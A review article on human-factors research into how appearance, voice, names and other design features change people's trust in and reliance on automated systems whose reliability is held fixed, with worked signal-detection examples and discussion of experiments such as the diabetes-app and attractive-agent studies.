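# How design features change trust in automation when reliability stays the same

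## What trust, reliability and calibration mean

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began studying trust in automation in earnest in the 1980s. This trust concerns people's attitude toward systems that do a job a person used to do, such as autopilots, alarms, driving aids and programs that suggest a diagnosis. Researchers broadly agree that people trust a machine less after watching it make mistakes, as Ingram (2023) concludes in a literature survey, *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*. But trust can also shift with how a system looks, how easy it is to use, how it addresses people, what it explains and how much control it leaves them, even when it is right just as often.

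Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, built a mock smartphone app that advised people on thirty questions about managing diabetes. The app gave wrong advice on ten of them, so it was right 67% of the time. Some participants saw the advice next to a picture of gears, and others saw it next to a still picture of a smiling female doctor. The advice and the errors were the same for both groups, but the people who saw the doctor followed the app more readily. The picture couldn't help them tell good advice from bad, because it held no information about which ten answers were wrong.

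### Trust, rated trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of research methods, treats this as the classic definition and stresses that people need trust only when the outcome is uncertain and someone has something to lose. For example, someone who checks a calculator's answer at a glance is not trusting the calculator in this sense.

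Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's advice or leaving the system in charge. Lee and See place trust partway along a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this chain, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may judge that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Confidence in one's own skill also matters, since a person who expects to do the job well by hand has less reason to use the automation.

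Trust is an attitude, which researchers cannot observe directly, so they ask people about it. Rated trust is the answer people give on a questionnaire, often a number from 1 to 7. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* criticises many researchers for reducing an attitude that changes during use to a single number, and newcomers to the field for often writing their own questions without validating them.

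Rated trust and reliance can diverge within one experiment. Pak and colleagues asked for a trust rating after every question and also scored what people did: 4 for agreeing with the app without looking at the alternatives, 3 for agreeing after looking, 2 for disagreeing after looking, and 1 for disagreeing without looking. Among younger adults, trust ratings averaged 4.46 with the gears and 5.40 with the doctor, and the behaviour score was also higher with the doctor. Among older adults, the ratings hardly differed (5.20 with the gears, 5.12 with the doctor), but the behaviour score was higher with the doctor (3.34) than with the gears (3.09). Across participants the two measures correlated at 0.35, so each accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the other. A claim that a design "increased trust" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers measured.

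In the same data, people agreed with the app on about 80% of questions where they rated their trust in it at least as high as their confidence in their answer, and on about 34% where they rated it lower. Whether trust turns into reliance may therefore depend on how it compares with self-confidence. However, people gave these ratings after choosing, so they may partly have fitted them to their choices.

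### Reliability, calibration and discrimination

Reliability is the share of cases in which the system is right. Calibration is how closely people's trust in a system, or their reliance on it, matches its reliability. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") means trusting it less. Both cause problems. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

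A person can trust one system about the right amount and still respond too little to differences between systems. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) restates this in terms of change, saying that a user's trust should rise or fall as a system becomes more or less trustworthy. A related concept, specificity, concerns whether a person trusts the right parts of a system. For example, a driver might have good reason to trust a car's lane keeping but little reason to trust its pedestrian detection.

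All of these terms describe a system, or one of its functions, over many cases. Users mostly decide one case at a time, so researchers also need the concept of discrimination, which is how well users accept the system's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Someone who accepts 70% of the advice from an aid that is right 70% of the time looks perfectly calibrated, but the advice they accept could include most of the aid's errors.

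### Where design features sit in Hoff and Bashir's model

The best-known attempt to organize the influences on trust is Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review, *Trust in automation*, which covers 101 papers containing 127 studies from January 2002 to June 2013. All the studies were experiments in which people worked with an automated system toward some goal. Hoff and Bashir used them to develop advice for designers and a model with three layers of trust. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), an article on programming tools, traces this three-layer division to earlier work by Marsh and Dibben.

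Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. It is fairly stable and varies with age, culture, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the difficulty and risk of the task, the workload, and the person's mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust is based on what the person knows about the system. Part of it, initial learned trust, exists before any use and comes from the system's reputation or experience with similar systems. The rest, dynamic learned trust, forms and changes while the person works with the system.

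Design features belong to learned trust. The model includes five of them:

- appearance;
- ease of use;
- communication style;
- transparency and feedback, meaning what the system lets the user see of its workings and results;
- level of control, meaning how much the system leaves to the user.

McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that, in the model, design features affect trust only to the extent that people think they affect the system's performance. The doctor's picture would then work by making people think that the app gives better advice. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* describes the model's feedback loop for a programming assistant. Users keep taking in information about how well the assistant performs, which changes their dynamic learned trust and, in turn, how much they rely on the assistant.

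If design features work this way, their effect should shrink as people gain experience of the real error rate. Pak and colleagues told participants after every question whether their answer was correct, and the picture of the doctor still made a difference. The results are averages over thirty questions, so they can't show whether the difference was shrinking by the end.

In recent work on AI, researchers have studied some of the five features much more than others. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, counted 20 papers on explainability, five on anthropomorphism (giving a system humanlike features) and one on perceived control. The evidence is therefore bound to be stronger for some features than for others.

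### What "independently of reliability" requires

To claim that a feature changes trust independently of reliability, a researcher has to vary the feature and keep the system's accuracy the same. According to Ingram, Muir argued in 1994 that early errors are especially likely to create mistrust, so both groups should also see the same errors at the same points. Pak and colleagues did this with an app that made its first mistake at question 8 for everybody, which gave people time to build up some trust.

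The other layers of Hoff and Bashir's model also have to be comparable across groups. Random assignment balances disposition on average, and giving every group the same task and setting keeps the situation similar. Participants also need to hear the same things about the system beforehand, because initial learned trust forms before they use it. In the diabetes experiment, all the app users heard the same warning that the app would not always be reliable.

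A researcher should not try to hold perceived reliability constant along with actual reliability. According to Hoff and Bashir, a design feature affects trust by changing how reliable the system seems.

Some features are harder to separate in this way. A clearer layout may help people make fewer mistakes of their own, and letting users overrule the machine changes how often user and machine together get the answer right. In both cases the joint result improves, and users may well credit the machine even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Experiments on ease of use and control are therefore harder to interpret than experiments on a picture.

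A fixed-reliability experiment varies a design feature while keeping the system's accuracy the same. If researchers run it properly, they can attribute a difference in ratings or reliance to the feature. They can also measure discrimination if the system is sometimes wrong and they count acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. The behaviour score used by Pak and colleagues pools all thirty questions, so it cannot measure discrimination. Researchers cannot learn from a fixed-reliability experiment how the feature would work in a much more or less accurate system.

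To test whether a design feature changes how closely trust follows reliability, researchers need a crossed experiment, which varies both the feature and the system's accuracy. *Brains or Beauty* (Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski) varied how reliable a software agent was and how attractive it looked. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) put people in a driving simulator and varied whether the automated car malfunctioned and how transparent it was. Researchers then look at the interaction, which is whether the feature's effect depends on the system's performance. In an invented example, people rate their trust in a good aid at 5 and a poor one at 3, and a friendly voice raises those ratings to 5.5 and 4.5. Rated trust has gone up for both aids, but the gap between them has shrunk from 2 points to 1, so resolution, in Lee and See's terms, has got worse.

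To compare how much reliability and attractiveness matter, researchers need a crossed experiment that varies both, but the result holds only for the versions they chose. Yuksel and colleagues conclude that reliability is not more important than attractiveness. If the versions had differed more in reliability, or less in attractiveness, the ranking might well have been different.

### A worked example

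Suppose an aid gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. Users accept 50 of the 70 correct answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Call a decision appropriate if the user accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice. That gives 50 + 15 = 65 appropriate decisions. (Rejecting wrong advice is only half the job, of course: participants who disagreed with the diabetes app still had to pick an answer themselves.)

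A standard measure of discrimination is d-prime, written d', which comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each piece of advice leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is, and that the user accepts whatever passes a personal threshold. Correct advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap, like two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie some distance apart. That distance, in standard deviations, is d'. To compute it, take the share of correct advice that users accept (H) and the share of wrong advice that they accept (F):

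d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and higher proportions give positive values. A d' of 0 means users accept wrong advice as readily as correct advice. In the example, H is 50/70, or 0.714, and F is 15/30, or 0.5. So d' = 0.566 − 0 ≈ 0.57, which is weak discrimination.

Suppose the designers give the aid a friendlier face. Users accept 60 of the correct answers and 21 of the wrong ones, and d' becomes 1.068 − 0.524 ≈ 0.54. Suppose instead that they keep the original face and add an error signal, a cue that varies from case to case with the chance that the aid is wrong. Users again accept 60 of the correct answers but only 6 of the wrong ones, and d' becomes 1.068 + 0.842 ≈ 1.91.

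| Version of the aid | Correct advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | All advice accepted (of 100) | d' | Appropriate decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 15 | 65 | 0.57 | 65 |
| Friendlier face | 60 | 21 | 81 | 0.54 | 69 |
| Error signal | 60 | 6 | 66 | 1.91 | 84 |

The face led to four more appropriate decisions without improving discrimination (the difference of 0.03 in d' is too small to mean anything with 100 cases). In signal detection terms, the face lowered the threshold but did not move the two curves, whereas the error signal moved them further apart. A person who accepted every answer from this aid without reading it would make 70 appropriate decisions, one more than the users who saw the friendly face.

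Calibration alone is a poor guide, as the column for all advice accepted shows. Overall acceptance is 65 for the original aid and 66 for the version with the error signal. Both are close to the aid's reliability of 70%, so by this measure users are about equally well calibrated to both. But they let through 15 errors with the original aid and 6 with the version that has the signal.

Suppose that the aid is right in only 40 of 100 cases and that users accept correct and wrong advice at the same rates as before. With the original design, they accept about 29 of the 40 correct answers and reject 30 of the 60 wrong ones, making about 59 appropriate decisions. With the friendlier face, they accept about 34 correct answers but reject only 18 wrong ones, for a total of about 52. The error signal would give about 82 if it worked as well as before. A uniform rise in trust therefore helps when the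 aid is mostly right and harms when it is mostly wrong, but it doesn't improve discrimination in either case. With these rates, the face stops helping when reliability drops below about 58%.

Real users might notice that an aid is wrong more often than not and become warier of it, even if it has a friendly face. A crossed experiment can test whether they do and whether the face delays that wariness.

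Counting appropriate decisions also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad in medicine or driving. At 70% reliability, the face led users to accept ten more correct answers and six more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the six errors outweigh the ten gains, so the friendlier face leaves users worse off even with the better aid.

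## Theories of why design would change trust

In Hoff and Bashir's model, a face or a tidy layout changes trust by changing how well people think a system performs. The model does not explain why a face would have that effect. The main explanations differ on whether a feature changes reliance or only ratings, whether the effect lasts, and whether users get better at telling good advice from bad, all of which experiments can test.

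### Three processes of trust

According to Lee and See, a person can have information about a system's performance (what it does and how well), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). New users have almost no record of performance to go on, so their trust often rests on purpose. In one study they cite, operators who had read what the automation was for began with a kind of faith in it and judged its predictability only later.

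People process this information in three ways. In the analytic process, a person reasons from evidence about how likely the system is to succeed and how bad a failure would be. In the analogical process, the person bases trust on a familiar category the system fits, or on rules and what others report. For example, people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. In the affective process, the person reacts emotionally when the system meets or violates their expectations, including ones they have never put into words.

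Lee and See hold that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task. Healthy players showed an emotional response, measured through the skin, before risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex chose immediate gains and did much worse. The task involved no automation, so applying its results to automation is an inference.

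Analytic reasoning takes time and some understanding of how the system works. When a system is too complex to work out, users rely more on how they categorize it and how it makes them feel, and these are the two processes that a design feature can most easily influence. A system that waits its turn may remind users of a competent assistant, and a realistic, well-ordered display may feel right. Lee and See warn that users who put a courteous system in the wrong category will form distorted expectations of what it can do.

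On this account, design should change how much people rely on a system as well as how they rate their trust in it, except when high self-confidence or lack of time keeps trust from affecting reliance. How long the effect lasts depends on whether people can watch the system work without relying on it. Suppose a clumsy control panel leaves an operator slightly wary of an automatic pump controller. The operator runs the pump by hand, never sees how well the controller works, and stays wary. Another operator with a little more trust switches the controller on, sees it succeed, and trusts it more. Experience can correct a first impression much more easily when an aid shows its advice whether or not anyone follows it.

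Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes how trust changes after a fault. In its simplest form:

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

Here T is current trust, T* is the level that present conditions support, and τ, the time constant, sets how slowly trust moves towards that level. A time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The equation comes from work on faults, but it also implies that a design feature has a lasting effect only if it changes T*. If a friendly face only raises initial trust by one point on a rating scale, about 0.37 of a point remains after one time constant and 0.14 after two. If the face instead raises T* for as long as it stays on the screen, the difference in trust persists during that time.

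The three processes improve discrimination only if the display shows something that varies with the system's capability. In one detection task that Lee and See describe, display brightness indicated each source's reliability, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources.

### Social responses to computers

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argue that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other. They think this tendency evolved because, for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people could respond socially without checking. A computer that uses language, gives instructions and takes turns provides enough of the same cues to trigger the response. This can happen even when users don't believe the machine is human, and Reeves and Nass think that few do. They sum up the tendency as "When in doubt, treat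 it as human". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, say that people apply social rules and expectations to computers mindlessly.

In the best-known test of the idea, 22 experienced computer users learned twenty facts from a computer that displayed only text. They took a quiz, and the computer then displayed praise of its own performance. Half evaluated the computer on that same machine, and half on another across the room. The people who stayed at the same machine gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, from a list that included "accurate" and "competent". Their answers also varied less, as answers do when people are being polite. Afterwards, all of the participants denied that they would ever go easy on a computer, and none said they had been thinking of the programmer. Reeves and Nass found the same pattern when they replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire.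 The effect was no stronger when the computer used a voice instead of text.

This result matters for how researchers measure trust. Both groups had worked with the same kind of computer and seen the same facts, so the higher ratings were probably due partly to courtesy. Users might likewise give a friendlier system higher trust ratings because they are reluctant to criticise it, even if they rely on it no more than before.

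In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) also found a change in behaviour. They asked 56 students to rank twelve items by their value for surviving in a desert, exchange views on each item with a computer, and rank them again. They told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be judged on their own work. The computer gave everyone the same comments, and a formula kept its ranking equally far from each student's first ranking. Students who shared an evaluation with the computer thought its information was better and moved their rankings further towards the computer's. Calling the student and the computer the "blue team" had no effect by itself.

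A shared evaluation gives people a practical reason to cooperate, so this conformity may not have been mindless. The experiment also couldn't measure discrimination, because the formula generated the computer's ranking without regard to which items would help in a desert.

People treat machines and humans differently in some ways. Lee and See describe a simulated pasteurization plant in which operators could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another person. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases, and trust dropped quickly in both when its performance declined. But how trustworthy operators thought they themselves appeared affected their willingness to delegate only when they believed they were delegating to a person.

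Reeves and Nass expect social responses to last. In their experiments, politeness affected the evaluation of a whole session, and they say that people can override the response only with an effort that is hard to sustain. But the responses may not last over decades. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, ran a direct replication of the original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. (CASA, short for "computers are social actors", is the usual name for the theory.) Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for emerging technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites the failed replication but hypothesises that the theory still applies to chatbots, because they are new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. Heyselaar's replication didn't test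 this hypothesis.

*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposed extension of the theory that could explain the change. With enough experience, people may develop separate habits for dealing with machines and use those instead of the habits they use with people. A social effect could then hold steady through a session but fade over years of use.

The social theory gives little reason to expect that design would help people tell correct output from errors. A computer programmed to praise itself does so whether its facts are right or wrong. However, people also know how to interpret a hesitant voice, and designers could make a system sound more hesitant when an error is more likely.

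### The halo effect and design as evidence

The halo effect occurs when one pleasing quality in a person raises others' opinion of qualities they haven't checked. For example, someone who finds a colleague good-looking may also rate the colleague as cleverer. On this account, a user who finds an automated system's screen attractive forms a good overall impression of the system and judges its accuracy from that impression. Lee and See cite findings that fit this account. Cool colours and a balanced layout can raise trust, and people often judge websites by surface features with no obvious link to what the system can do.

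The same user might instead be reasoning sensibly. A company that takes care over the screen may also take care over the parts that users can't inspect, in which case good design is evidence of good engineering. How strong the evidence is depends on how often the two go together. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all diagnostic apps are accurate, and that 80% of the accurate ones but only 40% of the inaccurate ones have a polished interface. Among polished apps, the share that is accurate is then

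0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 67%.

If half of all apps are accurate, and 80% of the accurate ones but only 40% of the inaccurate ones look polished, a user who sees a polished screen is right to raise their confidence that the app is accurate from 50% to 67%. If ready-made templates then become cheap and 80% of the inaccurate apps look polished too, only 50% of polished apps will be accurate, and users who still judge by appearance will overtrust the inaccurate ones.

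As long as more polished systems tend to be more reliable, polish can help people choose between systems, which improves resolution in Lee and See's sense. But it can't help them tell one system's right answers from its wrong ones, because the screen looks equally good with either.

An experiment that holds reliability fixed cannot easily show whether looks affect trust through a halo effect or because people infer accuracy from them. That inference is reasonable outside the laboratory, where looks and accuracy are linked, but researchers remove the link when they assign interfaces at random. Participants who go by looks will therefore seem biased either way. A better test would tell some participants that the researchers had chosen their interface at random. People who treat design as evidence should then stop giving it weight, while a halo effect should persist.

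Lee and See cite a finding that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, while an informal one made it seem less so. This fits inference, or judgement by category, better than a simple halo effect. If any pleasant picture raised trust, the informal one should have done so too, unless readers found it unappealing.

The two accounts also predict different effects on reliance and over time. If people take design as evidence of the system's accuracy, their reliance should change along with their ratings, and both changes should fade as they see its real record. A halo effect may change only the ratings, if people use their general impression to answer survey questions about things they don't know. It could also last longer, because people who admire the system may excuse its errors.

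### Predicting the system's errors

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) expect appearance to matter little once people know a system (*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*). In their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), trust is a person's confidence that they can predict when the automation will make an error. The user compares what the system does with how they expected it to perform in those conditions. A match raises the user's confidence in later predictions, and a surprise lowers it. Each comparison also improves the user's understanding of when the system fails.

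In this model, every other influence on trust works only by helping people predict errors. Even reliability matters only because it indicates how often to expect a failure. For example, one translation program might be right in 90 of 100 sentences, with errors that fall at random, while another is right in only 70 but makes all its errors in sentences with idioms. Users who know about the idioms can accept the second program's 70 correct translations and reject its 30 wrong ones, which makes 100 appropriate decisions. Users of the first program can do no better than accept everything, which makes 90. The first program's users still get more correct translations, so being able to tell correct translations from wrong ones doesn't by itself make the second program more useful.

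Carter and colleagues set two conditions for humanlike features. The feature has to communicate useful information about the situation, and that information has to help the user predict failures. They mention a cartoon figure that shrugged to show a semi-automated car's uncertainty, and attribute its success to that information rather than its humanlike look. A face that carries no such information may raise expectations and trust ratings at first, but the effect should fade quickly as the system fails to meet those expectations. They cite a study in which novices reported more trust in robots with humanlike head movements until they understood what the robots could do. Their own experiment tests both conditions with a ship-identification aid whose tone of voice could indicate doubt.

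Carter and colleagues measure what they call trust calibration with d', so their claim is about discrimination, meaning how well users tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The claim is therefore compatible with the result in the worked example, where a friendlier face led users to accept more advice without improving d'. HATEM rules out a lasting gain in how accurately people use the automation, but it allows for people to accept more advice early on.

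HATEM's definition of trust is open to objection. Someone who knows that a program always gets idioms wrong can predict those errors with full confidence. Under HATEM this is high trust, but under Lee and See's definition the person rightly distrusts the program with idioms. And if trust means confident prediction, the claim that only predictive information builds trust is close to true by definition. The model's substantive claims are that uninformative features leave d' unchanged and that any rise in trust ratings soon disappears.

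### Where the theories conflict and where they fit together

The theories disagree most clearly about whether a face's effect on trust lasts. If social responses are automatic, a face should trigger them at every encounter, which in the equation above means a permanently higher T*. HATEM implies that the face raises trust only at first. Researchers can test this by comparing early and late trials while participants learn which advice was wrong. Participants need this feedback because, under HATEM, the effect fades only if the automation falls short of their expectations. Even if HATEM is right, a reassuring face could therefore keep its effect for years on a patient who never finds out whether an app's advice was wrong.

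In other respects the theories are compatible. Lee and See's three processes are broad enough to include the others. Social rules and halos would work mainly through category and feeling, while treating design as evidence and predicting errors can involve explicit reasoning. The theories may also describe different stages of use. A system's looks and manner could affect whether someone tries it and how they take its first few answers. Trust could then depend mainly on the system's record, and only features that point to particular errors would keep making users better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

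The theories lead to the following predictions for a feature that carries no information about individual errors, such as a face or a colour scheme. The entries for the halo effect and for design as evidence are inferred from the mechanism.

| Theory | Reliance, or only ratings? | Does the effect last? | Does discrimination improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three processes (Lee and See) | Both, unless self-confidence or circumstances intervene | It can, especially if people must rely on the system to see how it performs | No |
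| Social responses (Reeves and Nass) | Both, though politeness may inflate ratings alone | Yes, while the social cues remain; possibly not once the technology is familiar | No |
| Halo effect | Ratings first; reliance if the general impression guides decisions | Possibly, if the impression colours how people see errors | No |
| Design as evidence | Both | Only until people know the system's record | Not within a system; it can help people choose between systems while looks and quality go together |
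| HATEM (Carter and colleagues) | Mainly ratings; perhaps more acceptance early on | No, given feedback on errors | No; only features that help users predict errors improve it |

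## Experiments on humanlike and attractive appearance

Researchers have tested whether a face, a name or a pleasant voice changes people's behavior or only their trust ratings, and whether the effect lasts. Their experiments have used medical apps, quiz assistants, simulated cars and robots.

### The doctor and the gears

For the diabetes experiment, Pak and colleagues recruited 45 undergraduates aged 18 to 26 and 45 adults aged 64 to 83. They chose people without diabetes to limit differences in prior knowledge. A third of each age group answered the thirty questions with no aid, a third used the app with the gears, and a third used the app with the doctor. App users could agree with the advice, disagree and choose from all four options, or look at the options before deciding, which carried a 30-second penalty.

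| | Younger, no aid | Younger, gears | Younger, doctor | Older, no aid | Older, gears | Older, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated trust (1 to 7) | – | 4.46 | 5.40 | – | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Behaviour score (1 to 4) | – | 2.98 | 3.29 | – | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Correct answers | 49% | 62% | 65% | 54% | 63% | 66% |
| Seconds per question | 40 | 43 | 27 | 89 | 78 | 76 |

The doctor raised younger adults' trust ratings by about 0.9 standard deviations and their behaviour score by about 0.8. It raised older adults' behaviour score by about 0.7 standard deviations but did not change their trust ratings.

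Both versions of the app helped people answer more questions correctly than they did alone, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the doctor and gears versions. People rejected some of the app's advice, but none of the four groups of app users averaged more than the 67% they would have got right by always agreeing with it.

People answered significantly faster with the doctor than with no aid, but not significantly faster than with the gears, so the tests only partly support Pak and colleagues' claim that the doctor sped up answers in both age groups. Any time saved may also reflect less checking, since checking took time.

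Several things could explain why older adults' ratings didn't change. They already trusted the app with the gears almost as much as younger adults trusted the one with the doctor, so their ratings had less room to rise. The doctor in the picture was in her mid-twenties, and Pak and colleagues speculate that people respond less to an agent who is obviously unlike them. They also suggest that a young face may have reminded older participants of stereotypes about age and poor decision-making. An experiment with doctors of different ages could separate these explanations.

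The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of looking human from the effect of suggesting medical expertise, because the picture of a doctor does both. People may have trusted the app more because the picture suggested medical knowledge, in which case a picture of someone without medical training would have increased trust little. Lee and See's account allows for this explanation, since it holds that people often base trust on a familiar category.

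### Attractiveness against reliability

Yuksel and colleagues varied a software agent's looks and its accuracy in the same experiment. Nineteen people aged 17 to 51 provided usable data. They answered four sets of 15 general-knowledge questions, with 40 seconds for each question and a search engine on a second screen. In each set, an agent whose face and voice were either highly attractive or neutral offered to help with six of the questions. A reliable agent was right on five of the six (83%), and an unreliable one on three (50%). Participants saw immediately whether each answer was correct and lost a point for every wrong one.

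The effect sizes below are eta squared values, which range from 0 to 1 and give the share of variation that a factor explains with the other factors set aside.

| Measure | Effect of reliability | Effect of attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Rated trust | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.39 |
| Perceived accuracy | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.51 |
| Correct suggestions accepted | 0.59 | 0.18 (not significant) |
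| Wrong suggestions accepted | 0.79 | 0.002 (not significant) |
| Time spent on questions with suggestions | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Participants thought the attractive agent with 50% accuracy was more accurate than the neutral agent with 83% accuracy. Yuksel and colleagues conclude from the ratings that attractiveness may matter more than reliability, and recommend making agents attractive to encourage people to engage with them. But these ratings clearly show poor resolution, because the agents' looks kept participants from noticing a large difference in performance.

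The figures for accepted suggestions are limited evidence that people's behaviour followed reliability, because the design produces much of that effect by itself. The reliable agent offered five correct suggestions and one wrong one, while the unreliable agent offered three of each. Someone who accepted everything would therefore accept more correct suggestions and fewer wrong ones from the reliable agent, even if they noticed no difference between the two.

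The effects of attractiveness don't have this problem, because attractive and neutral agents offered the same mix of suggestions. Attractiveness had large effects on both ratings and almost none on how many wrong suggestions people accepted. Its effect on how many correct suggestions they accepted depended on reliability (p = 0.047), and people accepted more from the reliable agent when it looked attractive. If that result is real, attractiveness helped people accept good advice without making them accept more bad advice. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from 19 people and the effect is one of 27 that the researchers tested.

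Participants also had little chance to learn how reliable each agent was, because they saw only six suggestions from it. An agent that guessed with a 50% chance of being right would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. Each participant saw the same two faces twice, once with good advice and once with poor advice. Yuksel and colleagues told participants to treat every agent as new, but memories of an earlier set of suggestions could still have affected later ratings.

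Attractiveness was also confounded with humanlikeness. The attractive voices varied in pitch, while the neutral voices were flat, and listeners in a preliminary test thought the neutral voices sounded more like machines. Participants may therefore have preferred the attractive agents because they seemed more human rather than because they looked better. The researchers later tested the voices without faces and found no significant differences, but only four people took part.

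### Names, voices and bodies

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) used a driving simulator to test whether people trust a car more when it seems to have a mind. One group of the 100 participants drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could steer and control its own speed, while the experimenter read out a script about its features and what was about to happen. The third group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers named it Iris, referred to it as female, and played recordings of a human voice reading nearly the same script. General Motors paid for part of the research.

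People thought that Iris was better at sensing, anticipating and planning than the nameless self-driving car, but they did not rate it significantly higher on trust (p = 0.14) or liking. The clearest difference came when another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that the researchers had made almost impossible to avoid. People in Iris had a smaller rise in heart rate and looked less startled to observers who watched the videos, with a difference of 0.68 standard deviations on the two measures combined.

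Waytz and colleagues call this combined measure behavioural trust, but staying calm in a crash doesn't necessarily show reliance on the car, because a friendly voice might relax people whatever they think of its driving. The share of time drivers spent looking away from the simulated road is a closer measure of reliance, and it hardly differed between the two self-driving groups (2.8% with the nameless car and 2.7% with Iris). Both figures are so low that a real difference could have gone undetected.

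People also blamed Iris, its designers and its company less than they blamed the nameless car and its makers. This was reasonable, since the other driver had caused the crash. It would be more worrying if a name and a voice also reduced blame when the car was at fault, but Waytz and colleagues did not test this.

Another simulator experiment, *Anthropomorphic Design and Self-Reported Behavioral Trust* by Lawson-Guidigbe, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, found less support for humanlike design. It compared a car with no humanlike features, a car with a voice assistant, and a car whose voice assistant also appeared as a hologram. People who saw the interface as more humanlike trusted it more, but the three interfaces did not differ significantly in how humanlike they seemed. The correlation may therefore reflect differences between people more than differences between designs, since someone inclined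 to see machines as human might also be inclined to trust them. Trust also converged during the drives, as the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model would predict once people get to know a system.

Other researchers have asked people to judge systems they have never used. BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health, ran two online studies in which it varied the name, appearance, voice and communication style of an AI system together. Participants judged the more humanlike systems more trustworthy, and voice affected their judgments slightly more than communication style did.

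A more human face doesn't always increase trust. Pinney (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, showed edited pictures of one small robot to 74 people, who found a cartoon face more trustworthy than a human one. Pinney connects this with the uncanny valley, the idea that machines become unsettling when they look almost human. Pak and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment by Bengtsson and colleagues in which people judged more humanlike computer partners less favourably.

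Judgements of pictures and descriptions measure only initial learned trust. They can help explain why someone tries a system, but not how that person responds to its repeated mistakes. *Interactions with Pseudo-Sapiens* (Haresamudram, 2025), a doctoral thesis on humanlike agents, reports video studies in which people could see how well an agent did its job. Performance seemed to matter more for trust than humanlike looks or behaviour.

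### Whether ratings move more than reliance

*More human-likeness, more trust* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that appearance can change trust ratings without changing reliance. Participants worked towards a shared goal with a computer, a virtual character or a human, whose advice they could take. They reported more trust in the more humanlike partners, but only the quality of the advice affected how often they took it.

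In the quiz experiment, attractiveness also changed ratings far more than it changed the number of wrong suggestions people accepted. Politeness may explain this. Reeves and Nass found that people are reluctant to criticise a computer directly, and giving the computer a face may make them more reluctant.

But behaviour sometimes changes more than ratings do. The older adults in the diabetes experiment relied more on the app with the doctor but didn't rate it as more trustworthy, and the people in Iris reacted more calmly but didn't report significantly more trust. Politeness can't explain either result, because it would have raised the ratings.

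The experiments also differed in how easily people could judge the advice for themselves. The quiz participants had a search engine, whereas the participants in the diabetes experiment knew little about the subject and had to spend time even to see the other options. Appearance may change reliance mainly when people have little other information for judging the advice, which would be consistent with Lee and See's account. To test this, researchers could give every participant the same aid and vary both its appearance and how hard it is to check its advice.

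If this explanation is right, appearance has the most influence where it can do the most harm. A person who can check an answer in five seconds will often catch an error despite a reassuring face, but a patient with no medical training may not. The face could also help that patient if the app is usually right and the patient would not otherwise use it. In the diabetes experiment, the app's advice drew on more knowledge than its users had, so following it more often made sense.

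### Trust that resists errors

Appearance might also affect how people respond once a system starts to fail. In three experiments reported in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), people received advice from a computer, an avatar (an on-screen character) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents fell less, and the difference was larger when there was more uncertainty. One explanation is that people expect humans to make mistakes and machines not to, so a machine's error surprises them more.

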